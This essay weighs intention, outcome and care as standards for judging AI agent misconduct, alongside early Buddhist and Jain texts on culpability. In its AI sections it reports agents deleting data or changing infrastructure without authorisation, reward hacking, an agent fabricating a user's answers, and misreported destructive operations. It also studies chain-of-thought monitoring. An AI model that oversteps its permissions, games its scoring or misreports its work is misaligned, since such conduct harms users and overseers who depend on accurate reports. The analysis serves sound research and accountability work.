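# Should AI misconduct be judged by intention or by outcomes?

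## What is the difference between judging by intention and judging by outcome?

Judging a harmful act by intention means asking what the person was trying to bring about, while judging it by outcome means asking what happened. A third option is to judge by a standard of care, which means asking whether the person took the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. The choice between these standards is old. In early Buddhist texts the moral weight of an act lies in its intention, in Jain texts unintended harm counts too, and criminal lawyers grade offences partly by the offender's state of mind. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to act on things that people own and depend on.

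Most of the systems in question are language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. A user then states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent plans and carries out many steps towards it with little human help (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with such agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. About nine in ten led to extra work and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. In some of the worse episodes, the agent ran destructive commands that nobody had authorised, including changes to cloud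 infrastructure that put users' data at risk.

### One deletion in four versions

Suppose an AI agent manages an accounting firm's file server. The disk is nearly full, and an employee tells the agent to free a fifth of the space. Four things could happen next.

In the deliberate deletion, the agent works out that one customer's records take up a fifth of the disk, that deleting them would meet the target, and that nobody has agreed to the deletion. It then deletes them. In the failed attempt, the agent knows the same things and issues the same command for the same reason, but the folder is locked and the records survive.

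In the careless deletion, the agent is clearing out temporary files using a search pattern. It never checks what the pattern matches, and deletes the customer's records along with the rest. In the careful accident, the agent lists the files, backs them up, tests the backup, and asks the employee to confirm the list before deleting anything. But years ago someone mislabelled the records as temporary files, which nobody could have spotted from the list. The agent deletes the records, and a hidden fault then destroys the backup.

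| Version | Condemned on intention? | Condemned on outcome? | Condemned on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed attempt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careless deletion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Careful accident | No | Yes | No |

Judging by intention and judging by outcome give the same answer only for the deliberate deletion. Judging by care gives the same answers as judging by intention, except that the careless deletion also counts as misconduct. This similarity is a little misleading. Under the care standard, the failed attempt counts as misconduct because an agent that sets out to destroy records is not looking after them, whether or not a lock stops it. A customer who sued for negligence over the failed attempt would still lose, because a negligence claim requires damage as well as a lapse.

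The last command might look much the same in all four versions, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to look at the steps before it. This is one reason to treat an agent's behaviour as goal-directed action that unfolds over time and adapts to feedback, as *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) does.

### Intention, foresight and care

Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* defines an intended effect as one that a person acts in order to bring about. The effect is at least part of the person's reason for acting, and if it doesn't happen, the action has at least partly failed. A side effect is a result that the person causes, and may foresee, but does not act in order to produce. Duff gives the example of Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. A court convicted him of murder on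 the ground that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. On Duff's account, however, Barrett intended only to make a hole in the wall, and the deaths were a side effect, because his plan would have worked just as well if nobody had died.

A small change to the server story gives a case of the same kind. In this version, the agent deletes a large folder of old videos to free space, knowing that the customer's records are in the same folder and take up almost no room. Losing the records doesn't help the agent meet its target, and the plan would have worked just as well if someone had moved them first, so their loss is a foreseen side effect. In the deliberate deletion, the agent needs the records gone because they are filling the disk. It intends their loss, even if it has nothing against the customer, because anyone who intends an end also intends the means to it.

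*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns this distinction into a test of the agent's choices. Suppose some other action would also be certain to produce the result. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent was acting for the sake of the result. For example, suppose the records will vanish even if the agent does nothing. In the deliberate deletion, doing nothing is then just as good, because the space is freed anyway. In the video case, it is not as good, because the videos would still be there. The paper's own example is a robot surgeon whose patient dies in an operation. If the robot was trying to save the patient, withholding surgery would not become as good a choice even if the patient were certain to die without it, so the robot did not intend the death.

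*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) gives two conditions for intention that fit the four versions. Intention does not depend on success, so the failed attempt still counts as intentional. An agent can also intend only what it foresees, which rules out the accident caused by a careful agent.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether foreseen side effects should count as intended. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, called them "obliquely" intentional and saw no crucial moral difference between them and effects that a person aims at. Duff takes a middle position, that people do not intend side effects but do bring them about intentionally when those effects gave them a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knows that they will leave marks, but normally it would be odd to ask them to justify it. If there was a reason to leave the snow untouched,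 they do have to answer for the marks, though they may not be at fault, since they may have had a better reason for crossing. An intention standard can therefore be narrow or wide. In the video case, the narrow form clears the agent, while the wider form requires a justification from it (or somebody).

An outcome is what an act actually brings about, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it. Calling the failed attempt bad because it nearly destroyed the records is a judgment about its risk, which we consider when judging how much care was taken, not when judging the outcome.

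Judging care means comparing the precautions someone took with those a reasonable person would have taken, given the stakes and what it was possible to know. An agent is reckless if it notices a serious, unjustified risk to the records and carries on anyway, and negligent if it never thinks to look. Criminal law ranks these among the guilty states of mind, with purpose at the top. It is not obvious who the "reasonable person" should be for an AI agent. A human administrator might be forgiven for not reading a list of forty thousand files before a deletion, but an agent can do it in moments, so perhaps the standard for it should be stricter.

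### How training by reward shapes an agent

Developers first train a language model on text, then usually train it by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring turned out to favour answers with creature metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after one model's launch. At a later stage, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses given without that personality.

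Scores usually stand in for something that is harder to measure. For example, designers may want code that works but score it by whether it passes its tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes reward hacking as a model finding a strategy that scores highly but is not what the designers wanted. In an early case, a program steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. Agents that use tools usually reward hack by exploiting weaknesses in the checking instead of doing the task, which is how *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking. The deliberate deletion partly resembles this, because the agent meets the number the employee gave it in a way the employee would never have accepted.

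Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can help show what an agent was trying to do. It would probably not mention the customer in the careless deletion, but might contain the whole plan in the deliberate one. However, it may not show all of the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's own disclosure that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

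### Misconduct without assuming a mind

Words like "trying" and "on purpose" seem to imply that there is someone who tries. Whether models have intentions is a separate question, and we should describe what they do without assuming an answer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, uses such words in a purely behaviourist sense. It calls an agent goal-oriented if it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, regardless of what, if anything, it experiences.

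In this report, an AI system commits misconduct when it misleads someone, goes beyond what it has permission to do, or damages something, and the people affected have not agreed to this and would object. We say "misleads" rather than "deceives" because some definitions of deception, including the one used in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), require intent. Our definition of misconduct includes accidents that happen despite care, even though the word sounds harsh for them, because excluding them would settle the question in favor of judging by intention.

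People who measure AI behaviour already work roughly this way. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown when the developer's objections make it visible, and they make no claim about what happened inside the model. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their work. They asked whether a reasonable user would get a false impression when the agent had accurate information available.

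Transluce's definition of a severe case, however, uses all three standards. A case is severe if the conduct is flagrant or the consequences are serious, with an exception for honest mistakes. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and filed them as the user's decisions. This did little harm, because the user noticed and the file was easy to withdraw, but the case counts as severe because the conduct was flagrant. A case in which an agent misreports an operation that wiped a live database also counts as severe, based on the consequences alone.

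### What the judgment is for, and who is judged

The right standard may depend on the purpose of the judgment. For example, when a model cheats on a test and the question is whether the test measures what it should, NIST, the US standards institute, considers the violation of the evaluator's intent relevant, but not the model's own intent. It treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue.

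Judging misconduct in general has at least four purposes. One is blame, which means deciding whether someone deserves reproach or punishment. Intention is obviously relevant to blame, but it isn't the only possible basis for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness without reference to intention, which it deals with separately.

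Compensation is meant to make up for a loss. The accounting firm's customer loses the same records in three of the four versions and needs the same help in each. In the fourth, the attempt fails, so there is nothing to compensate. Some compensation schemes don't even require proof of what caused the loss. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that about 60% of awards from the US vaccine injury fund come from settlements, in which the government never decides whether the vaccine caused the harm.

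Correction means changing whatever went wrong so that it stops. It can be worth doing even when there was no bad intention and hardly any harm. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. After the careful accident, the labelling of the files probably needs correcting, and the agent can stay as it is.

The last purpose is predicting what the agent will do next time. The deliberate deletion and the failed attempt seem to be equally good evidence for this, since the lock on the folder had nothing to do with the agent. But if the episode happens during training, the successful deletion earns a reward and the failed one does not, and Rogero notes that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. The outcome then changes what the agent is likely to do later, even if the intention was the same.

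Besides the model, we can also judge the developer that trained it, the deployer that put it to use (here the accounting firm), and the user who gave the instruction. One may be at fault when another is not. In the careless deletion, the developer may have tested the model thoroughly, while the firm let it delete files with no backup and the employee asked for nothing unusual. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how New York City's official chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that answer. The Harvard researchers whose work Farrar describes think the organization behind such a chatbot should still fix the mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.

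Hilbert would judge each human party by what it intended, knew or should have known, and does not treat the model as having intentions of its own. Hilbert compares the model to a die. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows what it will show. The maker of an ordinary die chose the range of results but not any particular throw, and still has to answer for the foreseeable risks in that range. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead suggests holding the makers of agents that cause harm intentionally to a higher standard than the makers of agents that cause it negligently or by accident. The developer's liability would then depend partly on an intention that no person had. Under Hilbert's approach, an investigator of the deliberate deletion would ask whether the developer should have foreseen that an agent under pressure to hit a target might destroy records to do it. Under the paper's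 proposal, the investigator would first have to establish what the agent was trying to achieve.

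## Why does Buddhist ethics judge an act by its intention?

Karma is Sanskrit for "action", and Buddhists use the word for acts that carry moral weight. In the *Nibbedhikasutta*, a discourse in the Anguttara Nikaya (6.63), the Buddha tells his monks, "It is intention that I call deeds." He explains that people first make a choice and then act on it by body, speech or mind. The discourse survives in Pali, the scriptural language of Theravada Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka, Thailand and Myanmar.

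The Pali word for intention here is cetana. Harvey (2011), in *An analysis of factors related to the kusala/akusala quality of actions*, takes it to cover the general motive for an act, its immediate objective, and the mental impulse that starts the act and keeps it going. Suppose a man gives a beggar a coin to impress a friend. His cetana includes the wish to impress, the aim of getting the coin into the beggar's hand, and the impulse that moves his arm. This is wider than intention in Duff's sense, since it takes in the impulse as well as the aims. A twitch of the arm has no cetana behind it, so it isn't karma. (The texts discuss the cetana of living beings, and whether an AI model could have any is a separate question.)

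Cetana is bad, or "unwholesome", when it comes from greed, hatred or delusion, and wholesome when it comes from their opposites, generosity, kindness and wisdom. Unwholesome acts bring their doer suffering, in this life or a later one. Harvey explains this suffering as the natural result of acting on a distorted view of how things are, and Buddhists don't think of it as a punishment that someone imposes. Intention is therefore a much easier standard for karma than for a court, because it produces its result without anyone having to find out what it was.

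### The debate with Upali

The Buddha's followers had to defend this view against the Jains, a rival movement of ascetics whom Buddhist texts call Niganthas. The longest surviving argument between them on the subject is probably *The Teaching to Upāli*, number 56 in the Majjhima Nikaya, another Pali collection. It begins when a Jain ascetic, Digha Tapassin, visits the Buddha near Nalanda. The Buddha asks him how many kinds of action his teacher, Nigantha Nataputta (known to Jains as Mahavira), counts as sources of bad karma. Tapassin replies that his teacher prefers to speak of "rods" rather than actions, and that of the three rods of body, speech and mind, the bodily rod is the most blameworthy. The Buddha says that he speaks of actions, and that mental action is the most blameworthy.

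Tapassin reports this to his teacher. Upali, a prominent lay follower, is delighted, because he is sure the mental rod is trivial compared with the bodily one. He sets off to refute the Buddha, boasting that he will win easily. The Buddha answers with four examples.

The Buddha's first example is a gravely ill Jain who refuses cold water, accepts only warm water, and dies for lack of the cold. The Buddha asks Upali where his teacher says this man will be reborn. Upali answers that he will be reborn among the gods called Attached-in-Mind, because his mind was still bound when he died. The man had kept the rule with his body until the end, but his rebirth depended on his mind. The Buddha tells Upali that he has contradicted himself, and Upali restates his position.

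Next, the Buddha describes a Jain who observes every restraint but crushes many small creatures as he walks up and down. Upali says that his teacher does not consider this "greatly blameworthy" if it is unintended, but does if the man intends it. Upali also concedes that his teacher classes intention under the mental rod.

Modern accounts of the Jain position in this debate disagree, so Upali's exact words matter. *Harmless Souls*, a study of early Jainism, presents the dispute as one about whether sins of the mind or sins of the body are the heaviest. Both sides put it that way at the start, but this can obscure the fact that, according to Upali, the Jains did take intention into account, at least where great blame was concerned. He does not say that a man who crushes insects by accident is blameless, and everything he says is compatible with a lesser degree of blame. Because Buddhists wrote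 the dialogue, including Upali's lines, it is better evidence of what they thought Jains believed than of what Mahavira taught.

For the third example, the Buddha asks whether a man with a sword could turn everyone in Nalanda into a heap of flesh in a single moment. Upali says that not even fifty men could, but he agrees that a holy man with psychic powers could burn fifty Nalandas to ash with one mental act of hatred. The last example is a legend Upali has heard, that the hatred of seers created four famous wildernesses. Upali then gives in, and says that the first example had already convinced him and he had kept arguing only because he wanted to hear more.

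The two examples about psychic powers are meant to show that a mind can do more damage than a body. Even if we accept that such powers exist, this ranks mental action by its outcome and gives us no reason to judge people by their intentions. The example of the crushed creatures does give us a reason, because the man's feet do the same harm whether he intends it or not, and Upali agrees that he is greatly to blame if he intends it. A Jain could still reply that intention makes a bodily act worse without being the worst thing about it.

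The claim that mental action is the most blameworthy also differs from the claim that intention is karma. Mental action includes coveting someone's property or wishing them dead, even if one never acts on it, while intention (cetana) also lies behind acts of body and speech. A translator's note in dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya* suggests that the Buddha may have considered mental action the most blameworthy because no karma arises without intention. The traditional commentary's explanation is that he was thinking of wrong views, which he elsewhere describes as the most blameworthy thing.

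Some of the Buddha's contemporaries apparently took him to mean that bodily acts don't matter. In *The Greater Analysis of Action*, a wanderer named Potaliputta claims to have heard the Buddha say that bodily and verbal action are "barren" and only mental action is "true". Samiddhi, a Buddhist monk, objects at once.

### What a completed killing requires

Later Buddhist commentators tried to define more exactly when someone has committed a killing. Gethin, in *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?*, found the same analysis in at least five places in the Pali commentaries. A killing has five components:

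1. There is a living being.
2. The killer perceives it as a living being.
3. The killer has the thought of killing it.
4. The killer acts.
5. The being dies as a result.

The second and third components concern the killer's mind, and the fifth, the victim's death, is an outcome. If the victim survives, the attempt may still be unwholesome, but it is not a complete "course of action". Gethin compares this distinction to the medieval Christian one between venial and mortal sins. Sobisch (2021), in *"Compassionate Killing" Revisited*, notes the same five components in the *Abhidharmakosabhasya*, a Buddhist work from outside the Theravada.

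It is odd that the fifth condition on this list is a death, because the same commentators define killing as an intention, namely the intention to kill when it leads to the effort that ends a life. One could read the condition as a point about the word "killing", which doesn't apply until someone is dead. On that reading, an attempted murderer might be as wicked as a successful one, even though the attempt wouldn't be called killing.

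But the commentators sometimes let facts outside the killer's mind affect the blame. They consider it worse to kill a large animal than a small one, and worse to kill a virtuous person than one with little virtue. Gethin treats these as rules of thumb, and thinks the point about virtue is really about the quality of the killer's intention. Intention can explain some of what the commentators say about size, since killing an elephant takes more determination than killing a mouse. However, they add that killing the larger animal is worse even when the effort is the same, because its body is bigger. I find it hard to see how we could learn anything more about the killer's state of mind from the animal's size.

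### How the monastic code grades fault

The Vinaya, the rules for monks and nuns, goes into much more detail. Harvey (1999), in *Vinaya Principles for Assigning Degrees of Culpability*, considers it the most explicit Buddhist writing on what makes a wrongdoer more or less culpable. The factors include knowledge, perception, doubt, intention, carelessness and remorse, and Harvey stresses that their importance varies with the kind of act.

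A monk who intentionally kills a human being must leave the order for good. The case rulings on this rule in dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* include rough parallels to the four versions of the server deletion.

| What the monk did | Closest version of the deletion | The Buddha's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed his father, aiming to kill him, and the father died | Deliberate deletion | Expulsion |
| Pushed his father with the same aim, but the father survived | Failed attempt | A serious offence, but no expulsion |
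| Sat down on a bench without checking it, and crushed a boy who was under a cloth | Careless deletion | A minor offence for not checking the seat |
| Shared food from his alms round, not knowing that it contained poison, and other monks died | Careful accident | No offence |

Intention matters most here. It separates the first two cases from the last two, and an accident never leads to expulsion, however much harm it causes. But the outcome also separates the first case from the second, and the care taken separates the third from the fourth.

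The rulings on pits show most clearly how outcomes affect the penalty. A monk who digs a pit, hoping that someone will fall in and die, commits a minor offence by digging it. If a person falls in and feels pain, the offence becomes serious. If the person dies, the penalty is expulsion. The monk's intention is the same in all three cases, so the difference in penalty depends on chance.

The code is lenient about some side effects. When a group of monks set fire to a forest grove and people burned to death, the Buddha found no offence, because the monks were not aiming at death. If they knew that people were in the grove, his ruling would excuse even a foreseen side effect. But a monk who gave another monk poison to test it committed a serious offence when the man died, although he had not been trying to kill him. The difference may be that the danger of testing poison on a person is obvious,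 which would make the second ruling something like a rule against recklessness.

The role of perception and doubt is clearest in the rule against killing animals. According to *The Animal Chapter*, part of a modern guide to the code, a monk commits a minor offence if he steps on a speck of dirt with murderous intent, believing it to be a bed bug's egg. If he steps on real eggs believing they are dirt, he commits no offence. Jain writers mocked this kind of excuse. A monk who is unsure whether the thing is alive commits the minor offence either way. He commits the full offence only if he believes it is a living creature and actually kills one.

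A few rules apply even to monks who had no bad intention. *The Alcoholic Drink Chapter* of the same guide explains that a monk who drinks champagne believing it is sparkling apple juice has still broken the rule against alcohol. The rule about checking seats and a rule against jumping off things also apply to monks who mean no harm. The Buddha made the rule against jumping after a monk leapt from a cliff and killed the basket-maker he landed on.

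We shouldn't infer moral blame directly from these penalties. Gethin points out that Buddhist texts distinguish acts that violate a universal moral principle from acts that only break a rule of the order. The commentators thought that even fully awakened people, who have no greed, hatred or delusion left, would sometimes break rules of the order. The order also had to consider its reputation, and when the Buddha rebukes monks in these stories, one of his complaints is that their conduct will affect people's confidence. That is a reason to forbid an act whatever the monk intended, much as an employer might forbid drinking at work.

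### Wrongdoing in ignorance

In the dialogue *The Questions of King Milinda*, a king questions a monk named Nagasena about Buddhist teaching. He asks who has the greater demerit, a man who sins consciously or one who sins inadvertently. Nagasena answers that the inadvertent sinner does. The king replies that they would then have to punish members of the court twice as hard for unintentional wrongs. Nagasena asks him to imagine two men who take hold of a piece of glowing metal, one knowingly and the other unknowingly. The king agrees that the second man would suffer the worse burn, and he accepts Nagasena's answer.

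Taken literally, this is the opposite of what the Buddha says in the *Nibbedhikasutta*. It makes more sense if the ignorant man knows what he is doing but not that it is wrong. A hunter who sees nothing wrong with killing still knows that he is killing. He may also kill more often and with less hesitation than a hunter with a bad conscience, just as someone who doesn't know that metal is hot will grip it more firmly. The Chinese version of the dialogue, the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*, supports this reading. There the king asks about a wise person and an ignorant person who both do evil, and objects that his own law punishes ministers severely and ignorant people lightly. Both wrongdoers seem to be acting on purpose. If so, the passage is about delusion, one of the three roots of bad intention, and not about accidents. The king's remark about his court in the Pali version still fits this reading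 badly, at least in English.

Later in *The Questions of King Milinda*, the king finds two sayings that he can't reconcile. According to one, a person who kills without knowing it accumulates very serious demerit. According to the other, which comes from the monastic code, someone who acts in ignorance commits no offence. Nagasena replies that some offences involve the cooperation of the mind and some do not, and that ignorance excuses only those that do not.

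The king accepts this, but it doesn't explain how the mind could cooperate in a killing that the killer doesn't know about. The translator's notes to *The Questions of King Milinda* reduce the difficulty somewhat. The translator could not trace the first saying to any scripture, and was unsure what the key Pali term in Nagasena's answer means, since it occurs nowhere else, so the saying and the answer are weak evidence against so many rulings. The translator did find rules in the code against acts that might kill unseen creatures, such as drinking unstrained water, but each excuses a monk who doesn't know the creatures are there.

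### Compassion and self-deception

People can be wrong about their own intentions, which is a more serious problem for the Buddhist view. In one case ruling, monks praised death to a sick companion out of compassion. In the commentary's version, he stopped eating as a result and died early. The monks feared they had broken the rule against killing, and the Buddha confirmed that they had and that the penalty was expulsion.

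According to Gethin, the scholar Damien Keown separated the monks' motive, which was good, from their intention, which was that the man should die. On this reading, a good motive is not enough to make an act right. The reading also fits Duff's account of intention, because the monks hoped to end the man's pain by means of his death.

Gethin thinks this imports a modern legal distinction into texts that work differently. According to the Abhidhamma, the systematic psychology of the Theravada tradition, nobody can intentionally kill out of compassion. The commentators therefore denied that compassion was the monks' final motive, and described the monks as "wanting his death yet not realizing that his death is what they wanted". Compassion may have come first, but a moment of aversion replaced it when they decided to speak. The commentators find a similar hidden aversion in a king who smiles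 as he orders a thief's execution. At the moment of decision, his mind contains a flash of unhappiness, too brief and too mixed with pleasure for most people to notice. Gethin suggests that the monks felt aversion towards the suffering itself, which they could not bear to face.

This is a plausible description of some mercy killings. Relatives who say they want a dying person's pain to end may partly want to stop having to watch it. But as a claim about every intentional killing, it is very hard to test, because if a killer sincerely reports only compassion, the commentators can always answer that the aversion passed too quickly to notice. Keown (2016), in *On Compassionate Killing and the Abhidhamma's "Psychological Ethics"*, defends the original interpretation and argues that the case reveals underlying problems in the Abhidhamma's approach.

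Other Buddhists did allow for such killings. In some texts of the Mahayana, the broad movement that later became dominant in East Asia and Tibet, a ship's captain learns in a dream that a man on board is about to murder five hundred merchants. He kills the man with a spear, expecting to spend a hundred thousand aeons in hell for it. Instead, he shortens his path to liberation by the same amount, and the would-be murderer goes to heaven. Writers often cite this as an example of killing made good by compassion. Sobisch doubts that this is the point, at least in the first version discussed, where the captain's reward seems to come from the merit of having protected and benefited so many people. If that is right, the reward depends at least as much on the outcome as on the captain's state of mind.

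Given that people can deceive themselves, the monastic rulings also seem to rely rather heavily on a monk's word. In several cases in dhamma.gift's collection, the Buddha asks a monk what he was thinking, the monk says he didn't mean to kill anyone, and the Buddha finds no offence. This may be reasonable when the monk has come forward himself, deeply worried, and the Buddha is the judge. An ordinary judge would have much less evidence of the monk's intention, and the commentators' own account of the mind implies that even an honest monk could be wrong about it.

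### Examining the effects of an act

Buddhist ethics judges an act by its intention, but the Buddha also often told people to look at results. He advised his son Rahula, then a novice monk, to ask before and during any action whether it would harm himself or others, and to stop if the answer was yes. Afterwards Rahula was to ask again, and if the act had done harm and was of a kind that ripens in suffering, he was to confess it and resolve not to repeat it. Harvey cites similar passages, including one in which the monk Ananda tells King Pasenadi that wise people criticise conduct that hurts oneself or others and strengthens bad states of mind.

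Most of this is compatible with judging by intention. Someone who realizes that a plan will hurt people and carries on can no longer claim to mean well in the way he could before. Thinking about effects beforehand is part of forming a good intention, and perhaps the only way to form one. Looking back afterwards can't change what one intended, but it shows what to avoid next time.

Harvey considers harm as well as intention. An act is also unwholesome if it causes harm that someone with a correct view of the immediate facts would have expected. A well-meant act that does harm because of a factual mistake can therefore still be wholesome. But if the person took too little care to find out the facts, Harvey thinks this "culpable carelessness" may make the act unwholesome to some extent. *Kamma & the Ending of Kamma* similarly states that an unintended act has karmic consequences only if it comes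 from carelessness about something for which one could reasonably be held responsible.

This is sensible, but I don't think it follows from the statement that intention is karma. Some careless people have decided not to look, and that decision is a kind of intention. But the monk who sat on the boy had probably never thought about the bench. We have to compare him with a monk who would have checked to find fault with him, which means judging him by a standard of care.

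### Killing a parent by accident

At least one group of Buddhists thought intention stopped mattering when the harm was bad enough. Buddhist tradition singles out five crimes that lead to terrible suffering immediately after death: killing one's mother, killing one's father, killing an arahant (a fully awakened person), wounding a Buddha, and splitting the monastic community. *Points of Controversy*, the English version of a Theravada record of disputes with other schools called the *Kathavatthu*, includes a debate about whether this happens even to people who commit the crimes unintentionally. The Uttarapathakas, a rival group, held that it does, and their main argument was that a mother killed unintentionally is still dead.

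The Theravadin speaker first asks whether taking a life by accident makes someone a murderer, taking someone else's property by accident makes them a thief, and saying something false by accident makes them a liar. The Uttarapathakas say no. The speaker then asks why these five acts should be an exception, and challenges them to cite a scripture that condemns the unintentional crime, since the scripture about killing one's mother refers to a person who does it intentionally.

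The last argument is about people who split the community. The Buddha had said that some of them are doomed for an aeon and others are not, and the speaker counts those who believe they are in the right among the ones who escape. This is clever because it shows that state of mind matters even within the five crimes. But it may prove less than the speaker wants, because a split over doctrine, unlike a death, is partly a matter of what people believe. The exchange ends with the Uttarapathakas replying with a verse about a schismatic who suffers in hell for an aeon.

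The Uttarapathakas agreed that an ordinary accidental killing is not murder, so they were not proposing to judge every act by its outcome. Their position is closer to strict liability, or responsibility for harm without proof of intention or carelessness, for a handful of the worst things a person can do. The Theravadins wrote the only account of the debate used here, so the Uttarapathakas may have had better arguments than the ones in it.

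## Why do Jain texts count harm that nobody intended?

Jains believe that karma is a kind of matter, which Shah (2026) describes as an extremely subtle substance that attaches to the soul. They also believe that every living thing has a soul. Gorisse describes a life as one soul's temporary entanglement with matter. At death the soul moves on to another entanglement, and the aim of Jain religious practice is to free the soul from these entanglements altogether.

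Johnson (2006), in *Are Jaina Ethics Really Universal?*, explains that in Jain doctrine karma builds up mainly through outward action, particularly harm to other souls. People stop this buildup and clear away existing karma by severely restricting their activity and disciplining the body. Jain doctrine leaves less room for good intentions to purify the mind than Buddhism does, since Buddhists identify karma with intention and believe that forming a good intention is already purifying.

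Jains believe that souls are almost everywhere, so harm to other souls is very hard to avoid. People, animals and insects are "mobile" beings, with two or more senses. "Static" beings, which have only the sense of touch, include plants and the tiny bodies that make up earth, water, fire and air. A mango has one soul, and a carrot may contain many. Monks and nuns vow not to kill any of these beings, cause anyone else to kill them, or approve of killing them.

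If karma is a substance, it makes sense to count unintended harm, just as someone who walks through a dusty room gets dust on their clothes whether they mean to or not. But the theory doesn't require this, since karmic matter might stick only to people in certain states of mind, and later Jains came to believe something close to that. The original reason may have been simply that an insect suffers just as much when the person who steps on it didn't see it. In the earlier book *Harmless Souls*, Johnson finds compassion at the root of early Jainism. Injury was bad at first because someone else suffered it, and the emphasis moved only later to what it does to the soul of the person who causes it.

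### The gourd and the baby

The *Sutrakritanga* contains the Jain side of the quarrel with the Buddhists. A chapter by Willem Bollée in Flügel's *Studies in Jaina History and Culture* (2006) describes it as the second oldest book in the scriptures of the Svetambaras, one of the two main Jain sects. In section 2.6 of the *Sutrakritanga*, some Buddhist monks stop a Jain named Ardraka on his way to see Mahavira and explain their view of intention.

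Bollée (1999), in *Adda or the Oldest Extant Dispute Between Jains and Heretics*, translates the exchange. The Buddhists say that a man who roasts a gourd on a spit, believing it is a baby, has the stain of killing on him, but a man who roasts a baby, believing it is a gourd, does not. They give the same two verdicts about a grown man and a lump of oilcake, the pressed seed left after oil is extracted. They add that if the cook mistook a person for oilcake, Buddhists may break their fast with the roast.

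A Jain wrote these lines, and Bollée considers the portrait exaggerated and mocking. The first verdict doesn't quite match Buddhist teaching, because roasting a gourd would show a bad intention but wouldn't meet the Buddhist commentators' conditions for a completed killing. The second verdict is closer to the real Buddhist position, although Buddhists did blame some kinds of carelessness. The line about breaking a fast looks like a joke at the Buddhists' expense, and Bollée points out that the Jain writer also assumes Buddhists fasted the way Jains did.

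Ardraka attacks the acquittal. He says that Jain monks consider it completely improper to use force on living beings, and that the opposite teaching is bad for those who teach it and those who listen. He also doesn't believe anyone could make such a mistake, and asks what a lump of oilcake has in common with a man. Then, apparently with sarcasm, he congratulates the Buddhists on having seen the whole world as if it lay in the palm of their hand. Finally, he criticizes them for killing a fat sheep, seasoning it with salt, oil and pepper, and claiming that eating it leaves no stain. In Bollée's translation, anyone who eats such food does wrong, even unknowingly.

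The remarks about oilcake and the sheep are different arguments. If nobody could honestly mistake a man for a lump of oilcake, then the man at the spit is either lying or hasn't looked, and one can condemn him for that without giving any weight to the outcome. *Harmless Souls* presents the Jain view similarly, saying that a careful and well-controlled person does not make such mistakes. The remark about the sheep comes closer to denying that ignorance excuses anything, though a Jain could also say that the diner should have asked where the meat came from. Ardraka says little about the man who roasts the gourd, so his reply doesn't show that he would excuse a would-be killer.

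The wording also depends a good deal on the translator. In Hermann Jacobi's 1895 translation, the first into English, the spit goes through the side of a granary rather than oilcake. Bollée objects that nobody could spear part of a mud granary, or of a storage jar a metre and a half high, and that the word normally means oilcake.

The translations also differ in other ways that affect the argument. In Jacobi's version, well-controlled men cannot accept a denial of guilt for unintentional harm, but the word "unintentional" is in brackets. Bollée's version doesn't contain the word and has these men condemn the use of force on living beings. The next verse is about a person who knows the nature of all living beings and hates to endanger them. Jacobi ends it by clearing this person of any sin, which sounds like a standard of care. Bollée is openly unsure about the ending and suggests it might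 be a question, "Why are there precepts?" Basing an account of Jain ethics on such uncertain lines would be risky.

### Sin without a sinful thought

Section 2.2 of the *Sutrakritanga* deals with accidents more directly. It lists thirteen kinds of action, two of which Lalwani describes in some detail in *Jainthology*. One is accidental harm, as when a hunter aims at a deer and kills a bird, or a farmer cutting weeds cuts a rice plant. The other is harm through an error of sight, as when a man kills a friend he mistook for an enemy. All three people acquire bad karma.

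All three people meant to harm something living, so these examples don't prove that the early Jains ignored intention. The hunter wanted to kill an animal, the man who killed his friend wanted to kill a person, and even the farmer was cutting living plants on purpose. Someone who judged only by intention could condemn all three for what they were trying to do.

Section 2.4 is more radical. An opponent, whom Johnson's *Harmless Souls* identifies as a Buddhist, describes a person whose mind, speech and body are free from evil, who doesn't kill, is unaware of what his mind and body are doing, and doesn't even dream. The opponent thinks such a person does nothing evil, but Mahavira replies that this person does do evil. He says the same of beings with bodies of earth, which have neither mind nor speech but still cause pain, and so count as "not abstaining" from causing it. Johnson concludes that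 for these early Jains "injury is injury", whatever the motive or lack of one.

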